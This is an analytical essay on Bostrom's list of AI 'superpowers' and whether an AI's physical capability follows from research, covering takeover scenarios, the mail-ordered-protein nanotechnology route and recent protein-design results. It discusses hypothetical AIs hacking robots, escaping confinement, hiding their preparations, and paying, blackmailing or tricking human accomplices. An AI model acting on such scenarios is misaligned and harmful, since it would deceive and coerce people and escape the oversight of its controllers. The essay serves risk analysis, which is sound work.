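# Technology research as a source of physical power in lists of AI superpowers

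## What does Bostrom's list of AI superpowers contain?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that could let an artificial intelligence take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He called them superpowers and presented them in a chapter titled "Cognitive superpowers". An AI could exercise all six through a computer. Control of the world also takes weapons, power stations and other hardware, but the list has no entry for building a machine, running a factory or using a tool. New hardware comes in through technology research, on the assumption that an AI good enough at inventing machines will also obtain them.

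Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the human one in nearly every domain of interest (p. 22). In chapter 6, he asks whether such a system could take over if it wanted to and began as mere software (p. 91). He discusses why it might want to in chapter 7.

To answer, Bostrom lists tasks that would matter in a struggle for control and asks whether a given system has the skills for each. He doesn't use IQ because a score means something for people only through data on how people with different scores do at school and at work. If somebody established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could actually do (p. 93).

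### The six entries

The list is Table 8 of the book (p. 94). The first column gives a task, the second gives the skills it requires, and the third, "strategic relevance", gives what a system that excelled at the task could gain from it. The table is condensed and reworded below.

| Task | Skill set | Strategic relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI; research on improving thought, in individuals and in groups | The system makes itself smarter |
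| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reaching distant goals; beating intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people and societies; persuasion | Recruiting human helpers; talking a gatekeeper into releasing a confined AI; swaying states and organisations |
| Hacking | Finding and using security flaws in computers | Taking over computing power; escaping confinement; stealing money; hijacking infrastructure and military robots |
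| Technology research | "Design and modeling" of advanced technologies, and of the paths to them | A powerful military force; a surveillance system; automated space colonization |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that has economic value | Wealth, which buys influence, services and hardware |

Bostrom does not present the six superpowers as a complete list, since the table's title refers only to "some" relevant tasks. He also does not treat them as independent. A system that was superb at intelligence amplification could use it to acquire the other five, and a superb strategist might acquire them less directly, for instance by arranging to become the system that human researchers choose to improve (p. 95). Bostrom expects a full superintelligence to have all six, but he leaves open whether a more limited system could have one for any length of time without the others (p. 93).

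Bostrom sets a high bar for a "superpower", which he spells out only at the end of the chapter (p. 104). For strategizing, social manipulation and hacking, the system has to be much better than the agents it is up against, namely rival planners, the people it wants to influence, and computer security experts. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, its capabilities have to greatly exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Therefore, no two agents can hold the same superpower at once. Bostrom adds in an endnote that a narrow AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would not have the economic productivity superpower, because the rest of the world economy would still be about ten thousand times larger (p. 277).

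The word "cognitive" in the chapter's title could explain why Bostrom's table omits physical skill, since lists of mental abilities often leave the body out on purpose. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten components, from general knowledge to speed, and excludes motor skill and touch in order to measure the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors. Moving a mouse pointer is about the closest its tests come to manual skill. This exclusion is sensible in a test of minds but suits Bostrom's table less well, because he had just set test scores aside in favour of tasks that affect who gets their way in the world, and making things is surely one of those.

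At least one reader of the book, asked in an online discussion whether Bostrom had missed any forms of superintelligence, named the ability to manipulate objects in the real world and argued that anyone who wants to understand future threats and benefits has to consider it separately. In 2014 an online reading group worked through the book chapter by chapter, and its page on chapter 6, *Superintelligence 8*, included a question about which strategically important cognitive skills Bostrom had left out of Table 8. One member suggested new physics research. Another listed human faculties ranging from nurturing to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. Neither proposed robotics or skill with the hands. But elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter found an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate more worrying than one that traded shares, because the shipping AI would know how to deal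 with the physical world.

More recent lists of dangerous capabilities also emphasize mental abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a table of selected capabilities that could help an AI escape human control, including autonomous planning and action, deception, and persuasion. The report adds that experts disagree on which combination would be enough for an AI to do so.

### From design to result

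In the technology research row of Bostrom's list, the skills are designing and modelling, which a computer can do on its own. The strategic relevance column lists an army, a surveillance system and a fleet of spacecraft, all of which are large collections of objects. Somebody has to test the designs, build the first working examples and then manufacture the products in quantity, but the row includes none of this work.

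Other rows have no such gap, or a much smaller one. A persuasive argument takes effect when the gatekeeper hears it, and a successful intrusion gives the intruder control of the computer. A drone design is only a file until the drone is built.

A current example shows what the skill set covers and where it stops. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 started from the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. OpenAI worked with the protein company Onava to test 322 designs in the laboratory, and 35 bound to their target, including at least one for each of the five targets. The figures appear in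 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work.

A computer had already selected all 322, so laboratory tests were needed to tell the 35 from the other 287. The success rate was far higher, 128 out of 182, when the model redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. This suggests the need for testing depends a good deal on how far a design departs from one known to work. A protein that binds in a test also needs much more work before it becomes a product that a factory can make by the kilogram.

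Bostrom was aware of some of this. On p. 95 he doubts whether a pure engineering AI could truly have the technology research superpower, since it might also need to understand what its users want, predict how a design behaves in real use, cope with unexpected malfunctions and procure materials. These abilities are needed to turn a design into a working device, but he counts them as "intellectual faculties", so his remedy is a broader mind. In an endnote, he adds that where ingenuity and modelling cannot replace physical experiments, a superintelligence's advantage may depend on its access to experimental apparatus (p. 277).

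That endnote fits poorly with the definition of a superpower. The research capability of the rest of civilization includes its laboratories, test ranges and workshops, and the people who know how to run them. An AI that only designed and modelled would have to outdo all of that by thought alone or acquire apparatus of its own. The entry could therefore mean supremacy in design, in which case the AI would need further help to produce the army in the right-hand column. It could also mean supremacy in the whole process of producing new technology, which would include physical capability without naming it. Bostrom's skills column supports the first reading, but the results he lists require something like the second.

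Bostrom's takeover story also omits the manufacturing step. The AI has "perfected" an advanced weapon with its technology research superpower and secretly "deployed" it before the strike (p. 97). He does add that a self-replicating weapon would need only a microscopic initial stock.

### Borrowing what already exists

The superpowers in three of the other rows would let an AI affect the physical world, each through something people have already built or can already do. On p. 97, Bostrom writes that an AI could hack into robotic manipulators and automated laboratories, persuade people to act as its arms and legs, or make money online and buy services.

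Hacking is the most direct of the three, and it has become a more serious route as robots have spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points to the humanoid robots that technology firms are developing for warehouses, factories and homes, and argues that an AI that hacked them would gain immediate leverage in the physical world. But a hacker gets only the robots that already exist, with the strength and dexterity their makers gave them, and keeps them only while somebody or something maintains them. Hacking can give an AI its first robots but not an industry, so the hacking row cannot fill the gap in the technology research row.

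Human helpers are more capable than most robots and much more numerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) concludes that a rogue AI would have to rely on people for physical action until robots are as dexterous and common as humans. Buying services is much like persuading people to help, except that the AI pays them. The skill set in the economic productivity row covers only productive *intellectual* work, so manual labour appears only among the things that money can buy.

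### Actuators, bodies and reach

In engineering, an actuator is the part of a machine that turns a control signal and a supply of energy into force or motion. Bostrom uses the word more broadly, for anything through which a mind can change the physical world. He writes that in a world full of people, an ordinary screen would be enough, provided that an accomplice reads it (p. 103). Someone stuck at work who phones a neighbour to turn off the oven is using an actuator in this sense. Because the neighbour supplies the skill as well as the movement, the caller does not need to know how stiff the knob is, but can only get done what the neighbour is able and willing to do.

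*Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) defines an embodied agent as one with a physical body that allows both sensing and motor control. Embodiment also requires the skill to use that body well. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, observes that an AI may explain correctly how to pick up a glass and still be unable to judge the glass's weight, get a stable grip or notice that it has begun to slip. The body needs sensors and moving parts, but it need not look like a person or an animal.

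(Critics have used the word in another way. A review of Bostrom's book, *machine learning futures 6* (2016), complains that it never acknowledges the embodied nature of human intelligence, but the complaint is about communication. People exchange bits per second where machines exchange gigabits, and the reviewer thinks that this bottleneck shaped the way humans think. Hands do not come into it.)

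Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach connects these ideas to the list. A system's direct reach is what it can do now. Its indirect reach is what it could come to do by first developing new abilities or tools. For example, a jar on the top shelf is outside a short person's direct reach, but it is within their indirect reach if they have wood and a saw to make a stool. The term "indirect reach" leaves out the time and materials required. Making the stool takes an afternoon, and the person can't make it without both the wood and the saw.

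Bostrom introduces the distinction to compare different forms of superintelligence, any of which could in time create the others (p. 58). In chapter 6 he applies it to skills, writing that a system with enough talent for intelligence amplification has all other *intellectual* abilities within its indirect reach (p. 92). This is fairly easy to accept for intellectual abilities, since a program that rewrites itself already has the material it works on. It is harder to accept for physical capability, because the system would have to get materials and tools from a world it does not yet control.

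How hard the case is depends on how much work lies between a finished design and the results in the right-hand column. For the surveillance system in the technology research row, that work has four steps. The first is experiment, to find out whether a new sensor responds to light, heat and dust as the model predicted. The second is building a prototype, watching it fail and repairing it until it works. The third is manufacturing a hundred thousand units that all work, at a cost the maker can afford. The fourth is a self-sufficient industry that can keep producing the sensors, and the chips, metals, electricity and spare parts behind them, when no human firm is willing to supply them. An AI could use human workers for the first three steps but would have to do the fourth without them.

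## Why is physical capability treated as a result of research?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) lists developments that could bring more equipment within an AI's reach, including drones and automation in laboratories and factories. He doubts that any of them would make a difference in the end, because a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands" (p. 99). On this view, an AI that has designed a sensor but has no industry to make it is closer to power than it seems, because a sufficiently intelligent AI will find a way to get the physical means it needs.

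This is the derivation claim: physical capability follows from research skill, so a list of superpowers needs no separate entry for it. Bostrom never puts it in those words or argues for it in one place, but passages from different parts of the book supply an argument with four premises:

1. Humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their bodies.
2. A capable enough mind can acquire the abilities it lacks.
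3. In a world full of people, such a mind needs only a minimal actuator to start.
4. The machines it invents then replace that actuator.

### Where the premises come from

The preface briefly states the first premise, that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws but humans have cleverer brains. Bostrom gives a fuller version at the start of Chapter 6. He writes that human brains have a slightly expanded set of faculties, which lets people pass on culture more efficiently, so knowledge and technology build up from one generation to the next. Enough has now built up to make space flight, factory farms and hydrogen bombs possible (p. 91). An entity much more intelligent than humans could accumulate knowledge and invent technologies faster, so it would plausibly be extremely powerful.

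The second premise, the most general form of indirect reach, is that a system with some sufficient set of capabilities could develop any others it lacks (p. 99). Bostrom makes this claim about a world in which the system has no competitors, and that condition is important.

For the third premise, Bostrom writes that the AI will need an actuator at some point, but that the hands of one "pliable accomplice" would probably be enough (p. 99). The accomplice only has to help the AI complete what Bostrom calls covert preparation, the phase of his takeover story in which the AI hides what it is doing.

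The fourth premise is that the AI then builds its own physical manipulators. Bostrom also considers takeovers that use only what people have already built, in which an AI captures a political process, manipulates financial markets or hacks into weapons. He suspects that these would be unnecessarily slow compared with manipulators that work at molecular or atomic speed (p. 97).

### Rapid infrastructure

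Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Bostrom cites often, had already argued that an AI would have reason to replace human hands. The argument appears in a draft chapter (Yudkowsky 2006), published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in a book that Bostrom co-edited for Oxford University Press. It answers the possible objection that a fast-thinking machine is no great threat because it can act only as fast as the people who carry out its orders.

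Yudkowsky agrees that the people would be slow. He calculates that physics would allow a brain to compute a million times as fast as a human one, even without shrinking or cooling it. At that speed, a year of human thinking would take 31 seconds. A helper who needed an hour to collect a parcel would hold up the AI for the equivalent of 114 years of thinking.

Yudkowsky then asks the reader to imagine human civilization locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through alien tentacles that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. People in the box would put all their creativity into finding the shortest path to faster manipulators outside. A fast AI would be in much the same position and would look for *rapid infrastructure*, his term for means of changing the physical world quickly and on a large scale.

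Yudkowsky's main candidate is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which tiny machines build products with atomic precision. It would be fast because small parts can move quickly. The engineer Eric Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would perform more than a million operations per second. It would also reach a large scale, because atoms are precise, plentiful parts, and machines that used them to copy themselves would multiply exponentially. Yudkowsky doesn't insist that an AI would use this technology. He sketches a route to it that uses proteins ordered by mail and would take about a week, but says he only imagined it. In his account, an AI would combine its modest abilities, as a hacker combines several minor flaws to take over a computer, and would try another path if one was blocked.

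This explains why both writers preferred new machines to human labor. An AI that relied on people would have to work at their pace, however well it planned. In Yudkowsky's account, once the AI had rapid infrastructure, everything that followed would happen on its own timescale.

The thought experiment shows that the people in the box would have a strong motive to find a shortcut to faster tentacles, but not that one exists. The shortest path might still take centuries. They would also have to build their first fast manipulator with the slow ones, so rapid infrastructure can speed up only the work that comes after it.

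Yudkowsky still held this view in later work. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a great deal of AI's power will come from its ability to advance science and technology. It separately considers how long inventing such technology would take, and concludes that physical tests would slow a superintelligence down but probably not hinder it much. The supplement estimates that the AI would think at least 10,000 times faster than a human on existing hardware. At exactly 10,000 times, the hour spent on the parcel would be equivalent to about 14 months of thinking, so the AI would still have a strong reason to want faster ways of acting in the physical world.

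### Did brains or hands make humans powerful?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the first premise in a review of Bostrom's book, and the reading group's page *Superintelligence 8* quotes that review. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis replies that a much larger increase, earlier in the evolution that led to humans, had no such effect. In Davis's paraphrase, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with people roughly as people compare with mice. Davis asks whether it might instead be like an elephant compared with a mouse. An elephant's brain is thousands of times heavier than a mouse's, but elephants have not gained the kind of power that humans have.

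Bostrom gives part of an answer on p. 57. He thinks elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their heads than humans do, and he attributes human achievements largely to specific features of the brain's architecture. The kind of superintelligence he has in mind exceeds the human mind in quality by at least as much as the human mind exceeds an elephant's, so a machine would not qualify by size alone.

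This accounts for the elephant, but it also means that power may not rise steadily with intelligence. If one particular feature of the human brain made the difference, adding more general intelligence might do little until another such feature appeared. Bostrom says that people would become superintelligent if they gained new mental modules as advantageous as those for language. That is more or less true by his definition, and it doesn't help us judge whether a given AI, however good at tests, has anything comparable.

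Members of the reading group disagreed about which feature was decisive. One listed three candidates from the literature on cultural evolution: the ability to handle symbols, the ability to process nested structures, and the ability to share goals. Another asked why general intelligence should get the credit, when the improvement might have been specific to storing and communicating information. If so, an AI seeking power would have an advantage, since software copies information almost perfectly. But human power would also depend on a large accumulated stock of knowledge, tools and trained people, which a newcomer would have to get access to.

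On the first page of chapter 1, Bostrom lists upright posture and opposable thumbs alongside changes in the brain, but marks only the brain changes as crucial. Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* that humans could not have reached their dominant position without the use of their hands. Fossils give this some support, because human ancestors walked upright millions of years before most of the growth in brain size, and made stone tools well before that growth was complete. Free hands may have made a bigger brain worth the extra food it consumed, and a bigger brain would then have made skilled hands more useful. If the two evolved together in this way, the history of our species is little evidence of what a brain could do without hands.

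Comparisons with other animals don't separate the two causes very well. Dolphins and whales have large brains but no hands and no technology. Chimpanzees have hands and use simple tools but have no industry. Elephants have large brains and trunks that can pick up small objects, but they have no industry either. So a large brain and a dexterous limb are not enough, but both may well be necessary.

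Over the past 20,000 years, human power has grown from stone axes to hydrogen bombs, while human hands and brains have barely changed. A defender of Bostrom could correctly argue that hands can't explain this growth, but the same argument applies to brains. One commenter in the reading group concluded that intelligence alone does not bring extreme power, because people need years to absorb the culture that makes them capable. Another replied that even Stone Age humans had spread across the planet in a way that chimpanzees never did, which suggests that their minds gave them a large advantage early on.

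An AI would not have to repeat human evolution, because it would arrive in a world that already has hands, tools and factories. Yudkowsky observes that people who call intelligence no match for a gun forget that intelligence produced guns. Humans had poor claws and teeth, and instead of improving them they "invented the battleground" on which they beat lions and wolves. A mind's physical power therefore depends less on what it is born with than on what it can get made.

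Yudkowsky's reply also changes the question from whether brains or hands made humans powerful to whether an AI can get the use of other people's hands, and on what terms. The first question no longer matters if an AI can rely on hands that already exist.

### Unnecessary, borrowed or acquired later

The claim that an AI needs no physical superpower can mean that physical skill is unnecessary, that the AI can borrow it, or that the AI will acquire it later. Only the last meaning treats physical capability as a result of research.

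Taken literally, "unnecessary" is false, since Bostrom himself says that an AI needs an actuator to remake the world. The online essay *Stuxnet, not Skynet* comes closest to defending the literal claim. It responds to people who think that computers can't hurt anyone because they have no arms or legs. It rejects the usual answer, nanotechnology, as probably wrong and in any case not needed, because fairly ordinary advances in drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots would be enough if AI strategists used them in a global coup. Even without a miraculous invention, though, the AI would rely heavily on the physical skill of others, because somebody built the drones and somebody has to load, launch and repair them.

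Borrowing fits the early part of Bostrom's takeover story well. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, grants that a team of AIs would far outthink humanity, but points out that they will depend on imperfect human hands for research and development until they have machines of their own. Helpers can be slow or clumsy, and they can change their minds. There is also a logical problem, because the means of borrowing (persuasion, money and hacking) belong to other rows of Bostrom's table. If borrowing makes a physical entry unnecessary, physical capability follows from several superpowers together and not from research.

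An AI does acquire physical capability through research, because it invents the machines and the skill to run them. But this is a poor reason for leaving physical capability off the list. Bostrom gives each of the other five superpowers its own row, even though intelligence amplification could supply them all. If hacking deserves an entry although an AI could derive it, so does manufacturing. The choice to list only cognitive powers has no bearing on how hard manufacturing is.

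Bostrom also doubts how much research skill can do by itself. He allows that a specialised engineering AI might have the technology research superpower and no other skills (pp. 93–94). He thinks this is most plausible if mastering a single field were enough to produce an overwhelmingly better technology. His example is an AI that designs molecular machines from a rough description and works out how to get from today's biotechnology to the first factory. But he cautions that the AI might also need other skills to interpret requests, predict how designs will behave in real use, handle malfunctions and procure materials (p. 95).

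The last two items on that list are only partly intellectual. To diagnose a malfunction, an engineer needs to know what happened, and a helper who reports that the device "just stopped" gives the engineer little to reason about. In procurement, an AI may know exactly which grade of steel to order but still have to wait for a mill to make it. A broader mind would handle both tasks better than a narrow one, as Bostrom says, but it would still depend on what its helpers noticed and what its suppliers had in stock.

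### Eventually and quickly

Even if an AI could eventually acquire physical capability, it might not be able to do so quickly, or before someone stopped it.

Bostrom's remark that an ordinary screen could be a sufficient actuator (p. 103) comes from a passage that assumes away both problems. The passage discusses a "wise singleton", a single coordinated power that has no outside opponents, is patient, and takes care over risks to its existence. Bostrom asks how capable such a power must be to go on to colonise a large part of the universe, and concludes that the threshold is very low and that humanity today is above it. He writes that one could even argue our species passed it soon after it evolved, and was well placed 20,000 years ago with stone axes, bone tools and fire (p. 104).

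In this sense of "can", Stone Age hunters could build starships. This sense suits Bostrom's purpose there, which is to think about the very long run. But an AI trying to take over a world full of people has opponents from the start and may not have much time.

Fast thinking shortens only part of technology research. Suppose human engineers need ten years to develop a new weapon, eight for thinking and two for building and testing. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need the two years, so it would be only five times as fast as the engineers. A better thinker might also need fewer prototypes, which would shorten the two years, but none of the four premises includes an estimate of how much.

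Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, raises a related difficulty for the second premise, using a model from Bostrom's book. In the model, intelligence *I* grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, *O*, divided by the system's resistance to improvement, *R*:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

As the system gets smarter, it contributes more of the effort itself, so Benthall sets effort at *O* = *aI* + *b*, where *I* is intelligence. If resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But resistance may also rise as the easy improvements run out. If it follows *R* = *cI* + *d*, the growth rate approaches *a*/*c*, and intelligence increases roughly linearly.

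Benthall then looks at prediction, a skill that many of the superpowers depend on. A system can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. Beyond that it needs better data, which it can't get by rewriting itself because it has to interact with the thing it is predicting. He concludes that worry about an intelligence explosion is misplaced. That goes too far, because his own table lists the difficulty of collecting data as unknown, and a limit on speed or accuracy doesn't show how far below it a system starts. But his point about data weakens the analogy between acquiring mental skills and acquiring physical ones. A program can revise its own code without interacting with anything outside the computer, but to learn how a new alloy cracks it needs physical tests, unless existing data or a good simulation already contains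 the answer.

Opponents make the timing even harder. An AI with the technology research superpower is by definition ahead of everyone else in research, but its opponents can cut the power, close the laboratory or arrest the accomplice without matching its inventions. This is why Bostrom's story needs a covert phase and an accomplice who goes unnoticed as well as being pliable.

Bostrom expects one project to gain a decisive advantage over all others if the takeoff is fast or medium (p. 104). But he uses "takeoff" to mean a rise in *intellectual* capability, and a fast one lasts minutes, hours or days (pp. 62–64). An AI could go through a fast takeoff without gaining any robots.

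Estimates of how long the physical part would take vary widely. Yudkowsky imagined a week for his route to nanotechnology. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, which would still leave people some time to react. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, an online essay, accepts that an AI might eventually build nanomachines but argues that its operators could delay this by years with a little cooperation from the rest of the world. According to the essay, the AI could not easily hide the work inside innocent projects, because most of what it had to learn would be specific to nanomachines. The argument assumes that the operators are watching and want to prevent it, so it does not apply to a careless laboratory.

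### What later lists include

Lists of AI abilities written since 2014 differ over physical capability, mostly because their authors want them for different things.

Some lists are meant for measuring minds. Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten components on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they removed six physical or sensory domains found in one version of the theory. They kept visual and auditory processing, however. If making sense of sounds is part of the mind, it's hard to see why making sense of touch is only a matter of sensor quality.

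*AI Evaluation* (2014) makes a better distinction by arguing that AI is concerned with how a system controls its sensors and actuators, not with their strength or power consumption. By this standard, a robot's skill in adjusting its grip when a glass begins to slip is a mental ability, but the force of its grip is not. A test of minds would then have a reason to include motor skill.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) leaves out physical capability but acknowledges that a system could score 95% on the paper's cognitive measure and still lack motor control, a sense of touch or the ability to navigate the real world. These therefore need a separate assessment. This comes close to denying that physical capability results from research, at least for what a system can do now. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also covers only cognition. It builds on Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI"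 framework, which does not require physical skill for general intelligence but counts it as making a system more general.

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) both include the body in their lists of human abilities. They use nearly the same scheme, with a sensory and motor category on which a model can score 0, 0.5 or 1. Both justify the category by saying that embodiment is central to human thought, and the first adds that a system without sensory and motor skills lacks the full range of human abilities. This may well be true of people, but it doesn't show that an AI needs its own body to do research.

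Other lists are also about power, as Bostrom's is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines a "prepotent" AI as one that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that humanity could not stop. It describes three capabilities, any one of which might be enough to make an AI prepotent. Technological autonomy means outperforming the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined. Replication speed means copying itself and consuming physical resources too quickly for people to intervene. Social acumen means manipulating nations into giving up control. The first two involve physical capability. A technologically autonomous AI could become unstoppable by expanding its scientific activities in the physical world, while rapid replication is physical from the start.

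Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, came closer to Bostrom's position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "powerful AI" has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design robots for itself. RAND's 2025 report on extinction risk from AI is further from Bostrom's position. It lists control over physical systems that could do the killing, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance, among the things an AI would need to wipe out humanity.

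| List | Purpose | Physical capability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Judging whether an AI could take over | No entry | An AI can borrow hands, then invent better ones |
| Critch and Krueger | Identifying routes to unstoppable AI | Part of two entries out of three | Physical expansion could overwhelm humanity |
| Amodei | Describing powerful AI | No body, but control of existing machines | A computer connection is enough to start |
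| RAND | Assessing extinction risk | Included | Killing and survival both take hardware |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Measuring general intelligence | Left out | The test is of the mind |
| *From Checklists to Clusters* | Measuring general intelligence | Left out | It needs a separate test |
| *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* | Interpreting AI performance | Included, with its own score | Human thought depends on the body |

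Replication speed is the entry that least fits the claim that physical capability results from research. Critch and Krueger illustrate it with a virus that destroys a much larger organism by taking its cells apart for materials. The virus is no more intelligent than its host and has done no research. It only has to get past the immune system and copy itself faster than the host can respond. An AI might need brilliant research to build its first self-copying machine, but if people had already built one, an AI of ordinary ability could be dangerous with it.

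## Could an AI build molecular machines from mail-ordered proteins?

Yudkowsky's week-long route to nanotechnology is the most detailed example of research skill turning into physical capability. Bostrom retells it on p. 98 of *Superintelligence*, in a box on "mail-ordered DNA". An AI designs some proteins, orders them over the internet, gets one person to mix them, and ends up with machines that can build almost anything. Computer programs far short of superintelligence have since achieved much of the first step, protein design. Nobody has demonstrated the last two steps, turning the proteins into a machine and using that machine to build up an industry.

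Proteins are chain molecules that carry out most of the tasks in living cells. A typical chain has a few hundred amino acids, of about 20 kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do, such as grip another molecule or speed up a chemical reaction. DNA stores the order of the amino acids. A large molecular machine called the ribosome reads a copy of that order and joins the amino acids together. Companies already make DNA and proteins to order for researchers.

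The end product of the scenario is a molecular assembler, a machine that would build things by putting molecules exactly where a program specifies. It would hold a reactive molecule against a chosen spot until it bonded there, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random. Supporters imagine many assemblers working together in a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes one that might fit on a desk, run on electricity and turn natural gas or propane into diamond-like products.

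### The five steps

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Find DNA sequences whose proteins will perform particular roles together | Research |
| 2. Email the sequences to laboratories that make DNA and proteins and deliver them | An existing service |
| 3. Pay, blackmail or trick somebody into receiving the vials and mixing the contents | Human labour |
| 4. The proteins form a primitive machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound | No new work, if the design from step 1 is right |
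| 5. Use that machine to build a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology | More research, and a first machine that works |

Bostrom assigns steps 1 and 5 to the technology research superpower and writes that the others require no more than human intelligence. He is probably right about step 3, since people regularly follow bad instructions from strangers online. Step 2 depends on a company agreeing to fill the order, and many suppliers now check orders for dangerous sequences.

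In this story, the only physical help the AI needs is a few deliveries and one human accomplice. If the plan worked, it would strongly support the derivation claim, because nearly all the difficulty would lie in thinking. But the story assumes that step 4 follows automatically from step 1. The accomplice mixes the vials and the machine assembles itself, without anyone measuring anything or placing a second order to correct the first.

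### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson questioned the scenario in December 2008, in the comments under his blog post "Whither Manufacturing?". In the post, he argued that people who talked about full-scale nanotechnology had generalized too much from the personal computer. They pictured a fridge-sized machine that would make anything from a few cartridges of raw material. Hanson saw no general law that production becomes more local, and he noted that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve their quality.

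In the comments, he told Yudkowsky that an AI would find it harder to build its equipment in secret if manufacturing stayed in large plants. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with good social skills could invent a cover story or pay bribes. Hanson said it might take more than a few mail-order proteins to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked why, since ribosomes are already "reasonably general molecular factories" and can also replicate themselves.

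Hanson answered that he was only pointing out how much intelligence the story assumed. A week-old AI that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into a small industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's next comment was about a different subject, the computing power of the brain.

Yudkowsky is right that molecular factories are physically possible, because every living cell contains them in the form of ribosomes. But ribosomes are less general than he implied. A ribosome can make an enormous range of products by joining amino acids in any order, but all of them are proteins. It can't make a whole ribosome, because about two thirds of a bacterial ribosome by weight is RNA, a relative of DNA. Other parts of the cell have to produce that RNA, so the smallest thing here that copies itself is the whole cell.

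Hanson was asking how far proteins are from an industry, and the existence of ribosomes doesn't narrow that gap much. Over billions of years, organisms that depend on ribosomes have built forests and coral reefs, but only humans have built a jet engine, and they needed mines and foundries to do it. A defender can reply that evolution never planned anything, and that a designer might get far more out of the same machinery. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, under a copy of a later essay, *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, imagined cells that used materials such as carbon nanotubes, which only factories can now produce in quantity. This may well be possible, but it is a hope about step 5, and the ribosome is evidence only for something like step 4.

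### Folding and design since 2020

When Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence was a famous unsolved problem. In 2020 DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a blind international contest, where it predicted many of the shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for some 200 million proteins. Yudkowsky was right that computation could solve the problem, and the solution took much less intelligence than his story supposed. He remarked in 2022 that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict protein structures, and that this objection had become less common since AlphaFold. But AlphaFold depended heavily on physical work, because it had learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured during the previous half-century.

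It also did only part of step 1. In Bostrom's version, the sequences must produce proteins that "fill specific functional roles in a complex chemical interaction". That is a design problem, which means finding a protein to do a given job. Structure prediction helps a designer check whether a candidate is likely to fold as intended, but it doesn't show how the folded protein will behave among many others.

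Protein design has improved too. 凤凰网 notes that 19% of the designs in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, bound to their targets. In OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model that had some specialised help, the figure was about 11%. The comparison is rough because the tests also differed in other ways, but GPT-6.2's success rate was within a factor of two of RFdiffusion's.

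Results for individual targets varied widely around the average. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 18 of GPT-6.2's 35 successful designs for one target and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others. An AI that needed a particular protein therefore could not count on the average.

GPT-6.2's method is closer to what Bostrom had in mind than its hit rate is. For one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα, the model first proposed ways the two proteins might fit together. It then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit, according to 凤凰网. On a computer test of building proteins around a fixed piece of structure, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier protein model, warns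 that computer-only tests are often of limited value because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

The first of the five steps has become much easier since 2008, at least for single proteins with simple functions. The second and third were never very hard.

### From binding to building

To pass OpenAI's main test, a protein had to stick to its target. An assembler would have to pick up a part, carry it to the right place, help it bond, let go and return for the next part. It would have to do this thousands of times in a programmed order, with a supply of energy for every cycle. Letting go is itself a problem, because designers of binding proteins try to make them grip tightly.

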